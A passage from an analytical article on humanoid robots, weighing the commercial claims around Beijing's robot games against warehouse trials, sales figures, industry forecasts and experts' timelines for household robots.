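The organisers want the Games to lead directly to commercial use. Jiang Guangzhi, who heads Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, argued in *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* that robots can "turn medals into orders" and go straight from the arena to a workplace if they master the practical skills tested at the Games. He also expects many of the contest rules to become technical standards.

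A hotel manager can learn more from watching 10 robots attempt the same job than from watching 10 promotional videos. Zheng and Yang report that the organisers designed the practical events after consulting businesses in retail, hospitality, manufacturing and other fields. The organisers also invited factories, hotels, universities and tourism companies to attend, and set up rooms in the venue where buyers could meet robot makers.

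The claim about standards is stronger, because industry has few common tests for chores and the Games already have defined tasks, time limits, deductions and an autonomy coefficient. With repeated trials and published scores, their tests could become a useful standard.

Jiang's claim that robots can go "directly" to work is much less convincing. The events test autonomy and, to some extent, speed and recovery, but they reveal little about long-term reliability and nothing about what a robot's work costs or whether the robot is safe around customers. A medal might justify giving a company's robot a trial, but a large order should depend on the trial's result.

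GXO is taking this more cautious route with Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, which it has worked with since 2024. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the companies will start expanded trials in working warehouses in 2027 and judge each use against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. They intend to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years, but only if the robots meet the targets.

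Hua Rong, marketing chief at Zeroth, a robotics firm at the Games, told CP24 that the real competition will be over whether a product can solve its users' problems after they buy it.

### How soon in factories?

Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told AP that the real measure of progress will be whether humanoids can work for hours in factories and warehouses without human control, and whether that work is worth money. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) identifies Hurst as a co-founder of Agility, which sells robots for this kind of work, so he has a commercial interest in this test. It is still a better test than a medal because it covers reliability and cost.

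Digit meets the first half of it, but the evidence for economic value is thinner. Crowe reports that Agility had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Most of a young company's losses may come from development spending, so they don't prove that customers get poor value, but the sales show that few customers were paying much. Agility also has an order for 1,000 robots from one customer, but according to GeekWire, the company hasn't named the customer and the order's value depends on reaching certain milestones.

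Sellers reports that the research firm IDC expects annual shipments of humanoids to exceed 750,000 by 2030. Another research firm, Gartner, predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in regular production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because many shipped humanoids aren't put to work. IDC estimates that only about 30 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into real-world work. The rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres.

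Few of these people doubt that a humanoid can do a narrow factory job, but they disagree about what would prove it worth paying for and whether another machine would do the job better. Gartner expects wheeled, purpose-built robots to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now. Even if a humanoid costs slightly less than a person, a machine without legs may be cheaper still.

### How soon in homes?

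Roberts believes humanoids are still a very long way from helping people at home. He thinks sending people to the Moon is more straightforward than building a humanoid that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher. The robot has to see each object, grip it with the right force and plan the next move, and a plate may slip at any point. He acknowledges that the vast sums now going into the field may speed up progress.

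Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He changed his mind because a plausible demonstration of useful work in a human space came much sooner than he expected. The remaining problems are mostly reliability and safety. He compares home robots with Waymo's self-driving cars, which were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

If a home robot took as long as Waymo to get from the first convincing demonstration to a product, and the demonstrations of late 2025 mark the start, it would arrive around 2040. Holson's estimate of "at least six" years allows for that, but a robot could arrive in six years only if robotics companies moved much faster than Waymo did.

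Wang Xingxing of Unitree is waiting for a robot that can enter an unfamiliar place and complete about 80 percent of everyday tasks from simple instructions. He thinks this could happen within two to three years, and within ten at the latest. But a robot that fails one task in five would still need someone at home to help it. Zhou, the data collector, thinks general-purpose household humanoids are decades away and that separate machines will do the chores instead, such as an arm in the kitchen and a folding system in the wardrobe.

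These forecasts are partly about different things. Wang's is about a breakthrough, Holson's about a home robot, and Zhou's about a machine with roughly human abilities. But the forecasters mainly disagree about how quickly failures will become rare. Figure's humanoids failed 44 percent of their trials in unfamiliar homes. If engineers halved that rate every year, it would fall to 1 percent in about five and a half years, which is close to Holson's minimum. Reaching 1 percent would take less than three years if they halved the rate every six months, and 11 years if they halved it every two years.

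Nobody yet knows which pace is realistic, and the last few failures may be the hardest to remove. Figure could help settle this by repeating its trials every year in new homes, with the same chores and the same strict definition of success.
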